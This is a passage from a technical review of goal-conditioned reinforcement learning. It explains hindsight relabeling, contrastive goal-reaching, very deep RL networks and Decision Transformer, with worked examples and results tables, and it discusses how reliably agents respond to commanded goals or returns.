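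The researchers then moved the pick-and-place policy from the simulator to a real arm without further training. A separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The arm succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, because the policy had learned from exact positions and was not robust to small errors in the estimates. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials are few, and a policy that works only 60 percent of the time would still succeed in all five about 8 percent of the time.

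### Goals that a single state can satisfy

In all these arm tasks, the goal is a set of three coordinates for an object. The operator can ask for any point in the region but can't ask the arm to move gently, to keep away from a glass, or to push the box as far as it will go.

This restriction comes partly from the method. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, list two assumptions behind HER: the reward for each goal must be binary, and a function must map each state to the one goal it achieves. Ordinary requests often break the second assumption. Many states satisfy "wash up the dishes", and a kitchen with clean dishes may also satisfy "empty the sink". The substitute goal can also be a sentence, as in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relabels a robot's failures with the tasks they happened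 to accomplish.

The choice of substitute goals can matter a great deal. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, used HER on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, in which a goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. They trained agents on small puzzles and tested them on much larger ones. If the goal is a particular tower, there are at least three ways to relabel an episode that failed to build it:

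- *State HER* takes the entire final state as the new goal, including irrelevant facts such as which other blocks are on the table. This solved 51.0 percent of the test puzzles.
- *Propositional HER* keeps the largest part of the original goal that the episode achieved, such as the bottom three blocks of the tower. This solved 82.4 percent.
- *Lifted HER* accepts the same structure made from different blocks. This solved 78.6 percent.

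The classical planner LAMA solved 80.8 percent of a very similar set. The state version did worst, perhaps because its substitute goals were often harder than the original. Rebuilding a whole scene is more work than building one tower in it. The lifted version did better than the propositional one when the goal was a single fact, such as being in a particular place in a maze. Such a goal has no smaller part to achieve, so propositional HER had nothing to relabel and found no successful episodes in 120 hours of training. Lifted HER used whatever place the agent had reached as the goal and solved all the test mazes.

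HER also requires that the agent be told its goal. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, the agent must infer a hidden task from its own experience, for example by searching for the spot that gives a reward. HER doesn't transfer directly because the agent infers its task from a batch of recent steps, and if each step has a different substitute goal, there is no single task to infer. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) instead give all the steps in a batch the same substitute task, for example a place that the agent reached in the episode the steps came from. With this change, agents trained on sparse rewards did about as well as agents trained on distance-based rewards.

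### "Never touch the glass"

Suppose an operator wants the arm to push a box to a target without touching a glass. Two episodes can end in exactly the same state, with the box at the target and the glass upright, even though the arm brushed the glass in one of them. The predicate f_g(s) can't distinguish these episodes because it depends on a single state, while the goal depends on the whole history of the episode.

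One solution is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do It for HER* for a simulated car in a parking lot, with goals such as reaching point A, then point B, and never entering an unsafe area. The operator writes the goal as a logical formula, and a program turns the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that tracks progress. For this goal the automaton needs a few states, such as "A not yet reached", "A reached", "finished" and "entered the unsafe area". The researchers attach the automaton's state to the car's state, so each combined state contains all the history that matters, and HER can use it as a substitute goal.

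They add a second kind of relabeling, which works because the automaton is only a calculation. If the car drives from A towards B before it has properly reached A, the program can copy the record and mark the copy "A reached". The copy is accurate, since the car would have moved the same way. In the hardest parking task, the agent learned a successful policy only when the researchers combined this with HER. However, each formula has its own automaton, and they trained separately on each task. Changing "never enter the unsafe area" to "enter it at most once" requires a new automaton, and presumably new training.

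Relabeling can also make it harder to learn to avoid dead ends. One of Ståhlberg and Geffner's puzzles involves making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If the agent gives the gluten-free ingredients to the wrong children, it can no longer feed the others, and the episode fails. HER then changes the episode's goal to feeding only the children who have eaten, so the episode counts as a success. Ståhlberg and Geffner conclude that the agent gets no training data on how to avoid such dead ends for the original goal. Some of their trained agents did very well on this puzzle, but only because the researchers picked the best of ten runs.

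### "As far as possible"

A request to push the box as far as possible doesn't fit either, because wherever the box stops, it might have been possible to push it further. An operator could ask for 30 cm, then 40 cm, and so on, but then the operator is doing the maximizing and the agent is only reaching the points it is given. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer also has a goal with no finishing point.

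Two papers from 2020 extend relabeling to such goals by treating a task as a reward function. In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) used families of tasks that reward an agent for reaching a target while saving energy or avoiding an obstacle, with different weights on each aim. After each episode, their method draws some tasks at random and calculates the total reward the episode would have earned in each. It then relabels the episode with the task in which its total ranks highest compared with those of recent episodes. A slow movement might rank near the bottom for speed but near the top for saving energy, so it becomes an example of how to save energy. The method reached better final performance than the alternatives with as little as a fifth of the experience.

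Ranking is necessary because raw rewards aren't comparable between tasks. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that relabeling each episode with its highest-scoring task tends to assign everything to the easiest task. They treat relabeling as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behavior what reward an agent was pursuing. The probability that an episode τ should have the task ψ is then

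$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t, a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\Big),$$

where p(ψ) is how common the task is, the sum is the episode's total reward in that task, and Z(ψ) measures how much reward is available in the task overall. Subtracting log Z(ψ) prevents generous tasks from winning automatically.

Suppose there are only two possible episodes and two equally common tasks. The episodes earn rewards of 9 and 8 on the energy-saving task, and 2 and 6 on the speed task. Z(ψ) is the sum of the exponentials of a task's two rewards, so log Z is about 9.31 for energy and 6.02 for speed.

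| | Energy reward | Speed reward | Energy reward − log Z | Speed reward − log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 9 | 2 | −0.31 | −4.02 |
| Episode 2 | 8 | 6 | −1.31 | −0.02 |

By raw reward, both episodes are examples of saving energy. After the subtraction, episode 2 becomes an example of speed, which is more useful because it is the fastest episode. Ordinary HER is the special case of the formula in which each task's reward is 0 for ending at a particular state and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. The formula then assigns all the probability to the state where the episode ended.

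These methods widen the goal space, but the designers still choose the family of reward functions in advance, and the agent can only accept goals from that family.

### Goals that exploration never reaches

HER can relabel an episode only with an outcome that occurred in it. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out that the agent therefore learns only about goals along the paths it has taken, which cover a smaller fraction of the possible goals as the environment grows. In *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Lyu and Sato (2024) add that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance from the start.

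In one type of puzzle that Ståhlberg and Geffner tested, a truck that holds a single package has to deliver several packages to the same place. Random driving occasionally delivers one package but almost never two, so the agents learned to deliver only one. The best method solved 12 of the 100 test puzzles. In their hiking puzzles, exploration produced so little useful experience that none of the three versions of HER solved any of them.

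Lyu and Sato tried to get more out of the same experience by running it backwards. If the corridor robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4, a program can add a record of it moving left from cell 4 to cell 3, though this never happened. Adding these records improved performance in several simulated mazes, especially symmetrical ones. But the method works only if every action can be undone and somebody supplies a formula for undoing it, so it would be little use for a task with irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs.

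*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that learn partly by imitating their relabeled episodes, and so have nothing to imitate if they have never reached the requested goal from their current state. The method takes the places the agent did reach, computes the actions the current policy would take to reach each one, and pushes the agent's behavior for the requested goal towards a mixture of those actions. For example, a robot that has never reached the kitchen from the bedroom may have often reached the hall, and going to the hall is a reasonable start. The method assumes that the agent can always get from one state satisfying a goal to any other such state. This is usually true when the states differ only in which way a robot at the same spot is facing.

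### Learning about 512 goals at once

HER trains on a handful of substitute goals per step because each one adds to the computation. Matthews and colleagues removed this limit for finite goal sets, returning to Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal after every move. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs a table of Q-values, with a row for every goal and a column for every action. One pass through the network can therefore train all the goals, and the operator selects a goal by reading its row. The method needs a way to check which goals each new state satisfies, but not a function from states to goals.

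They tested LEO on Craftax, a game of exploring, mining and crafting, with 512 goals, such as collecting one piece of wood or standing next to a particular monster. Training on all 512 was only 34 percent slower than training on one goal at a time. Relabeling every step with every goal in the ordinary way would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

LEO did much better than HER on average and made progress on many hard goals, but it was often worse at easy ones. A network that receives the goal as an input can use all its computation for that goal, whereas LEO computes answers for 512 goals and discards 511 of them. To reduce this disadvantage, the researchers trained LEO alongside an ordinary goal-conditioned network and combined their outputs. LEO discovers roughly how to reach a new goal, and the other network learns from the resulting successes and becomes more precise. The ordinary network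 never learned to collect coal in the full game on its own, but it did with LEO's help. Each of LEO's rows is a separate output, so adding a 513th goal means adding a row and training it, as with a horde of demons.

Even the combined system fails at many goals. These are some of its success rates in a simpler version of the game, after a billion steps of training:

| Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
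| Collect one piece of coal | 98% |
| Stand next to iron | about 95% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 91% |
| Stand next to a diamond | about 35% |
| Collect one piece of iron | 0% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0% |

To collect iron, a player has to make a stone pickaxe and then walk up to iron. The agent can do either on request, but it can't collect the iron. Presumably it almost never did both in the right order by accident and then mined the iron, so it had almost no successes to learn from. With the same weights, the agent is nearly perfect at one goal and useless at another that seems only slightly harder, even though the operator can request both in the same way.

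## Contrastive goal-reaching: more skill from deeper networks without a reward function

Hindsight experience replay still needs a reward for every goal, so somebody has to decide how close to the target counts as success. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the reward in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their method trains a network to recognize which states tend to follow which actions, and the agent uses this to reach whatever state it is asked for. They present it as evidence that relabeling, usually added to another algorithm, can be a learning algorithm by itself. Later work on the method also includes a test missing from the earlier systems, in which skill rises a great deal while the commanded goals stay the same.

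### Telling real futures from random ones

Training starts with a recorded step in which the agent took action a in state s. The algorithm draws a *positive example*, a state s⁺ from later in the same episode, and a *negative example*, a state s⁻ that came later than some other randomly chosen step, usually in a different episode. It picks the distance to the positive example at random, favoring nearby states. With γ = 0.99, the average distance is 100 steps.

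A network called the *critic* gives each combination a score f. As in a UVFA, the score is the dot product of two embeddings, one for the state and action and one for the possible future state. Training adjusts the network to maximize

$$\log \sigma\big(f(s, a, s^{+})\big) + \log\Big(1 - \sigma\big(f(s, a, s^{-})\big)\Big),$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability that the state really did follow. Every state an episode visits thus becomes a positive example for itself as a goal. No reward enters the calculation.

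Suppose the recordings of the corridor robot contain these frequencies:

| | Later state is cell 5 | Later state is cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After going right from cell 3 | 40% | 5% |
| After going left from cell 3 | 10% | 20% |
| After any recorded step | 20% | 10% |

The critic sees "right from cell 3, then cell 5" as a positive example twice as often as it sees it as a negative one (40 percent against 20), so the best probability it can give is 2/3. The score that produces 2/3 is log 2, or 0.69. In general the best score is

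$$f^{*}(s, a, g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g)},$$

where p(g | s, a) is how often g follows that state and action, and p(g) is how often g turns up as a later state overall. Going left from cell 3 gets log(10/20) = −0.69 for cell 5, so a robot with cell 5 as its goal should go right. For cell 1 the scores are −0.69 for right and 0.69 for left, and the robot should go left. How common the goal is overall affects both actions equally, so it never changes the choice. Apart from this factor, e^f is a Q-value, for a reward proportional to the probability of being at the goal on the next step. A second network, the policy, learns to choose actions with high scores for goals drawn at random from the replay buffer.

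The critic's frequencies come from episodes with many different commanded goals. If the robot's goal was usually cell 4 when it went right from cell 3, it would have stopped there, and the critic would underrate going right as a way to reach cell 5. Q-learning avoids this by assuming that the agent takes the best next action. Eysenbach and colleagues' proof that their method improves the policy requires discarding episodes that the agent would have been much more or less likely to produce under the goal it reached than under the commanded goal. Discarding these episodes sometimes hurt performance in their tests, so they left this step out.

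The method still did well. In one task, a simulated arm had to move an object from one bin to another without any guidance along the way, and of the methods compared, only contrastive learning solved it. When the arm had to work from camera images, contrastive learning succeeded less than half the time, but the other methods made no progress.

### From 4 layers to 1,024

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have between two and five layers, while those that process language or images can have hundreds. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Very deep networks are hard to train, so the team used three known techniques: shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, a step that rescales values between layers, and a smooth activation function called Swish. Removing any one of them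 hurt performance.

They tested depths of 4 to 64 on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. These are seven of the results:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 |
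| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the gains from deeper networks as 2 to 50 times. The full range is from 1.8 times to about 1,000 times, but the largest ratios occur where the shallower networks scored close to zero. In the humanoid's big maze, the 64-layer agent spends only 6 percent of its time near the goal.

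The deep agents beat every baseline on eight of the ten tasks. The baselines included soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with and without hindsight relabeling, and two methods that imitate relabeled episodes. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first and the deep agents caught up but did not pass it. Deeper networks also take longer to train. Training the humanoid without a maze took 11 hours with 64 layers, compared with half an hour for SAC. However, on seven tasks the deep agent passed SAC's final score in less time than SAC took to finish training.

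Scores often jumped once the networks reached a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, but with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall blocks the way, the humanoid struggled and collapsed with 64 layers, but with 256 it vaulted over the wall or sat on top and wriggled across. Scores in this maze kept rising up to 1,024 layers, although the policy network in that run had only 512 because its training broke down at 1,024. The 1,024-layer run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

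In the U-shaped maze, the goal is the same position beyond the wall whether the network has 64 layers or 256. This comes close to Bostrom's picture of moving along the axis of intelligence while the final goal stays fixed, though "goal" here means only an input, and the skill is confined to one kind of task. With more skill, the humanoid also began vaulting over the wall. Nobody had asked for this, and an operator who wanted it to walk around the wall could not specify that.

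### Why depth helped, and where it did not

Wang and colleagues compared the scores of a 4-layer and a 64-layer critic in a maze where the ant must first walk away from its goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high scores near the start, apparently because it relied on straight-line distance. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the route around the wall. Kang and colleagues corrected this reliance on straight-line distance by using a distance between embeddings, but here extra layers were enough to reduce it.

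Better scores also produce better experience, since a capable agent visits more places. To separate the two effects, the researchers had one network collect all the experience and trained both a deep and a shallow learner on it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so its advantage did not come only from its data. When the collector was shallow, both learners did badly, because a deep network cannot make up for places the collector never visited.

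They also tested the ant on pairs of start and goal that never occurred in training. Training pairs were at most 3 units apart, while the test goals were 4 to 6 units away around a U-shaped maze. The 4-layer agent reached only the easiest goal, at 4 units, while the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the hardest. To do so, it had to combine short trips it had practiced, which is harder than the interpolation in Lava World, but the places were familiar.

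Deeper networks gave little or no benefit to SAC or to TD3, another standard algorithm, with or without relabeling. They also mostly failed to help when the contrastive agent learned from a fixed set of recordings. In two of three such tests, performance fell sharply as the network grew from 4 layers to 64.

Later papers have found other ways to reach the same skill. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) gives the critic three actions in a row instead of one, and a 2-layer network then did about as well in the ant's hardest maze as an ordinary 16-layer one. *ANCRe* (2026) reassigns the connections inside the network, which let a 16-layer network match or beat a 64-layer one. Depth can also help without a contrastive loss. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to predict when the agent will arrive at a goal. Its deep agents matched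 the contrastive ones at manipulation and did 2 to 8 times better at long-distance locomotion. Depth therefore seems to be one of several ways to raise competence without changing the goal space, and which of them works depends on the algorithm and the data.

### One hard goal or many

With hindsight experience replay, a robot arm learned faster when its targets varied, even if only one target mattered. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave a contrastive agent the same hard goal in every episode, such as a peg inside a narrow hole. Random actions never achieved any of the three arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. The agent first succeeded at putting a lid on a box after about 3,200 episodes on average, at moving a block between bins after 9,300, and at inserting the peg after 15,900. It considerably outperformed an agent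 that practiced on a range of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people.

But the agent used the single goal only while gathering experience. The critic still treated every visited state as a goal, and the policy still trained on many goals from the buffer. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the hard goal alone, performance fell. Both findings therefore indicate that learning about many goals helps with one, but they differ on which goals to command during practice.

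The difference probably comes from how the agents explore. An arm trained with hindsight experience replay explores mainly through random noise in its actions, so varied targets spread its experience over more of the table. When Liu and colleagues gave SAC with hindsight relabeling a single hard goal, it rarely succeeded. The contrastive agent, however, explored systematically long before its first success. It learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up.

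Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that, under an assumption about what the critic learns, the agent in effect maximizes a reward for visiting states whose embeddings are similar to the goal's. Before training, almost all embeddings are alike, so almost every state seems similar to the goal. Each failed attempt makes the states along the route less similar to the goal, and the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. Once it finds the goal, the states on the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent repeats the route. In a four-room maze, commanding random goals did not reduce the similarity of places the agent visited often, and it explored poorly.

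The researchers then gave one patch of the maze the same embedding as the goal, and the agent often detoured there, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided the room and took another route. These results are mixed evidence that goals can be separated from skill. Researchers can redirect an agent by changing what counts as similar to the goal, without designing a reward. But the same embeddings also hold what the agent has learned about the maze, so a mistake in that knowledge can send it to the wrong place. In one test, Bastankhah and colleagues moved the agent's starting point close to the goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest region with a similar embedding, though a shorter path led straight to the goal.

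### How much the commanded goal matters

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, propose a measure that exposes agents that ignore their goal input, which they call *goal sensitivity*. For N possible goals it is

$$\mathcal{C}(s, \pi) = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{g} \sum_{g'} \Big[ J(s, g, \pi_g) - J(s, g, \pi_{g'}) \Big].$$

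J(s, g, π_g) is how well the agent does at goal g when given g as input, and J(s, g, π_g′) is how well it does at g when given g′ instead. The measure is therefore how much better the agent does, on average, when given the right goal rather than a random one.

Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 3, has exactly two steps, and must end in cell 1 or cell 5 as requested:

| Robot | Average success | Goal sensitivity |
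|---|---|---|
| Goes to the requested cell | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always goes right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes to the other cell | 0 | −0.5 |

The maximum is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two goals and close to 1 for many. The third robot responds perfectly to its input but does the opposite of what the operator wants, much as Deep Blue might if its evaluation function were negated.

A score of zero means that, on average, commanding a goal makes the agent no better at reaching it. The policy may ignore the goal it is given, or the environment may leave the agent no control, as when a conveyor belt carries the robot to cell 5 whatever it does. Gains on some goals can also cancel losses on others. For example, a robot with four goals scores zero if it obeys one request and mixes up the other three, so that each leads to the wrong cell, even though every request changes its behavior. We therefore can't conclude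 from a zero alone that an agent lacks skill or has a fixed goal of its own.

For two common definitions of success, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that average performance over all goals equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N. The table shows this for being at the goal at an exact time. The other definition, which contrastive learning uses, rewards the agent for as long as it stays at the goal. Under either definition, an agent's average performance can improve only if its behavior depends more on which goal it receives. The proof requires a finite number of states, all equally likely to be the goal, which is not true of the humanoid. If the result holds approximately there, the gains from depth were also gains in goal sensitivity.

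The equality fails when the agent only has to reach the goal at some point before a deadline. The best route to one goal may then pass through another, so the agent also succeeds at a goal it was not given, which lowers its sensitivity but not its performance. The best behavior can also depend on how success is defined. For example, an agent may be able to cross a river by a jump that rarely succeeds or by a slower walk over a bridge. If the deadline is too short for the bridge, only the jump can succeed, but an agent with more time should take the bridge. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues saw a similar effect in the humanoid. When they trained it only to arrive as soon as possible, it lunged at the target and fell over, so they changed the training to reward staying there for several steps.

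## Decision Transformer: asking a model for a chosen score

Wang and colleagues made the humanoid more skilled by training deeper networks, so each level of skill had its own weights. A return-conditioned policy takes the desired return as an input, so one set of weights can produce many levels of skill. Its training is also a form of hindsight relabeling, with a score as the label instead of a place.

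### Turning the Q-function around

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed the idea, and *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a working algorithm. An upside-down agent takes a return as input and outputs an action, the reverse of a Q-function, which takes an action and predicts its return. The agent's commands have the form "collect this much reward in this many steps".

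Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny environment. In the starting state, going left earns 1 and ends the episode. Going right earns 2 and leads to a state where the only action earns −1 and ends the episode. The right response to a command then depends on both numbers:

| Command in the starting state | Action |
|---|---|
| Collect 2 in one step | Right |
| Collect 1 in one step | Left |
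| Collect 1 in two steps | Right |

With a set of recordings, an agent could find its answers by counting. For state s, desired return d and number of steps h, the probability of action a is

$$B(a, s, d, h) = \frac{N^{a}(s, d, h)}{N(s, d, h)},$$

where N is the number of recorded stretches that start in s, last h steps and collect exactly d, and N^a is how many of them begin with action a. The count is useless for a command that never occurred, so Srivastava and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the action instead. This is ordinary supervised learning, since every recorded stretch supplies both a command, computed afterwards, and the action that began to fulfill it. It needs no Q-values and no bootstrapping.

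Nothing in this training favors high returns. To get them, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best episodes in the replay buffer and requested slightly higher returns. If the best episodes average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, the agent receives requests between 100 and 120. Some new episodes beat the old ones, enter the buffer and raise the next requests. The method did better than two established algorithms at dodging fireballs in a 3D game, but it was slower than the other algorithms at balancing a double pendulum. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode, it kept much of its performance, while the other algorithms became unstable, slowed down or failed.

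They also requested a range of returns from a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most of the agent's later training used episodes with returns close to the maximum. Some other agents did not produce very low returns on request. Correlation is also a lenient test, because an agent that always obtained exactly half the requested return would have a correlation of 1.

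Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar method at the same time. They observed that an episode with a mediocre score is a perfect example of how to get that score, so every episode can be used for training. In one version, they replaced the return with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted for that state. This worked better, but the method still performed much worse than the best reinforcement-learning algorithms.

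Both groups found that training was unreliable or gave worse results when the network received the request as just one more number beside the state. They got better results from networks that multiply their internal signals by numbers computed from the request, which makes the request hard to ignore.

### Decision Transformer step by step

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, takes a sequence of items called tokens and predicts the next one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied it to recorded episodes. For each step, they compute the return-to-go, the reward still to come, without a discount factor. Then they write the episode as

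$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T,$$

where R̂ is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. The network learns to predict each action from the tokens before it, usually limited to the last few dozen steps. It learns to continue recorded behavior, and no part of the training pushes it to maximize the reward.

Suppose a recorded episode has three steps with rewards 3, 0 and 2. Its total is 5, so the returns-to-go are 5, 2 and 2. The network learns that in state s₁, with 5 points to come, the recorded agent took action a₁.

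Now a user wants 10 points. The user enters 10 as the first return-to-go, along with the starting state, and the network predicts an action. After each reward, a program subtracts it from the target:

| Step | Return-to-go given to the network | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | not yet known |

At step 4, the input means roughly "act as the recorded agents did when they went on to collect 5 more points". If the episode ends before step 4, the agent has collected 5 points, 5 fewer than requested. If it collects more than 10, the return-to-go becomes negative, and a network that uses this input properly should then stop collecting points.

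In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model on random walks through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. When they asked for the highest possible return from each point, the model produced shortest paths without having been shown how to find them.

### The results of 2021

Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with two other ways of learning from fixed recordings. One was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately gives low values to actions that the recordings don't support. The other was behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions without any return input. On four Atari games, with 500,000 recorded steps for each, these were the scores on a scale where a random player gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100:

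| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The researchers also tested Decision Transformer on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated bodies that run or hop, where an expert scores 100. It averaged 74.7 over nine sets of recordings, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behavior cloning. Later methods have beaten all three scores.

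Decision Transformer far outperformed CQL, a Q-learning method, on a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, goes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. It gets a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. Trained on 10,000 random episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for CQL. Q-learning has to pass the value of the key back through every step between the key and the door, while Decision Transformer's return-to-go marks the successful episodes from the first step.

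Chen and colleagues did just as well by imitating only the successful episodes, a simpler method that got 95.1 percent. On eight sets of recordings of simulated bodies, six of them from D4RL, imitating the best tenth averaged about 56, roughly the same as Decision Transformer. Much of Decision Transformer's skill on these tasks therefore seems to come from picking out good recordings. On Atari, where recordings were scarce, imitating only the best ones did badly, scoring 28.5 in Breakout. Decision Transformer apparently learned something there from the weaker episodes too. It also lets the user choose the quality of performance, whereas a model trained on the best tenth can only imitate that tenth.

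### A place to reach or a score to get

The same training works with other kinds of label. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, trained a plain network with two hidden layers to predict recorded actions from the state and an outcome. In one version, the outcome was a state that the episode went on to reach, and in the other it was the average reward still to come. They compared the two in mazes, where a simulated ant has to walk to a given spot, and in a kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several chores such as opening a microwave:

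| Tasks | Return as input | Goal as input |
|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes, average score | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Kitchen, average score | 1.0 | 54.0 |

Emmons and colleagues suspect that the spatial information in a goal helps the network generalize. Goal labels also preserve more information about failed attempts. If the ant walks to the wrong corner, its return is 0, the same as if it had never moved, but a goal label records which corner it reached. However, the goal version requires someone who knows what the reward is for and can enter the right location, while the return version requires only the scores.

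The goal-conditioned network can also pursue many goals. Emmons and colleagues trained it on random behavior and then gave it randomly chosen goals. It succeeded 95.8 percent of the time at moving a door and 81.8 percent at pushing an object, but only 14.8 percent at turning a valve with a robotic claw.

A new goal changes what counts as success, while a new return changes only how much success the user is requesting. The spacecraft agent accepts any number as its desired return, but the user can't use that number to ask it to hover above the hill on the left. To get that behavior, someone would have to recompute the rewards in its recordings and retrain it. In terms of Bostrom's two axes, a goal input tests whether the goal can vary while the skill stays fixed, and a return input tests whether performance can vary while the goal stays fixed.

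One could count "score exactly 50" and "score exactly 200" as different goals. Srivastava and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe a successful agent as one that correctly follows many commands. Competence would then mean how accurately the agent matches the requested score. But these goals differ only in the amount of a single quantity, which the reward function defines.

A low score on request doesn't show that an agent lacks skill. The corridor robot, for example, took a detour to meet a low target. The return input sets how much of its skill the agent uses, and the highest score it can reach depends on the training and the recordings. Bostrom's intelligence axis concerns what an agent can do, so the depth experiments with the humanoid test it more directly. Return conditioning adds narrower evidence about whether a user can choose any level of performance below the maximum.

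### Does the model deliver the requested score?

Chen and colleagues plotted the returns they requested against the returns the model obtained. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the simulated bodies. In Seaquest, the model could exceed the best recorded episode when they requested a higher return.

Emmons and colleagues found a less orderly pattern. They trained their return-conditioned network on recordings of a walking body controlled by two policies, one mediocre and one expert. When they requested a score of 100, they got about 70, but when they requested 110, they got about 105. The network could reproduce either kind of walking but nothing in between, so raising the requested score switched it from one to the other instead of improving the walking gradually. An operator would have to learn by trial which number gives which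 result.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) want to control the score a model reaches, for example to match a computer opponent to the skill of the person playing. They tested Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated ant and tracked the return-to-go, which is the requested score minus the reward collected so far. It fell almost in a straight line to far below zero, whatever score they requested. The model kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had met its target.

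They traced this to *attention*, the step in which a transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. In the first layer, the states got most of the weight and the returns-to-go got very little, so the predicted action depended mainly on the recent states. The two groups had met the same difficulty in 2019 in a different kind of network.

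The solution in the paper is to take the returns-to-go out of the competition. One added component applies attention only to them, so their weights must add up to 1 among themselves. Another rescales each state or action token by numbers computed from the return-to-go at the same step. Tanaka and colleagues then requested seven evenly spaced returns from each model, on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest 100. In their results, the average gap between requested and obtained returns was 44.6 percent smaller than Decision Transformer's on the simulated bodies and 65.5 percent smaller on Atari. The paper's introduction gives the reductions as 54.9 and 34.4 percent, but those figures are close to the shares of the error that remained. The reduction varied a lot between data sets:

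| Recordings | Error of Decision Transformer | Error of the return-aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, mixed quality | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah, one mediocre policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Seaquest (Atari) | 42.5 | 21.0 |

A model that always scored 50, regardless of the score requested, would have an error of 28.6 on this scale. Both models had larger errors than that on the last simulated body, HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Its recordings came from a single policy of middling skill, so they presumably contain few examples of much higher or lower returns.

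Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found the same weakness in newer models. On HalfCheetah, several variants of Decision Transformer showed almost no response to changes in the requested return. On the recordings from one mediocre policy, Decision Transformer and three of its variants had root-mean-square errors between 28 and 30, measured as the gap between requested and achieved scores. A model that scored about 43 regardless of the request would have an error of about 30.

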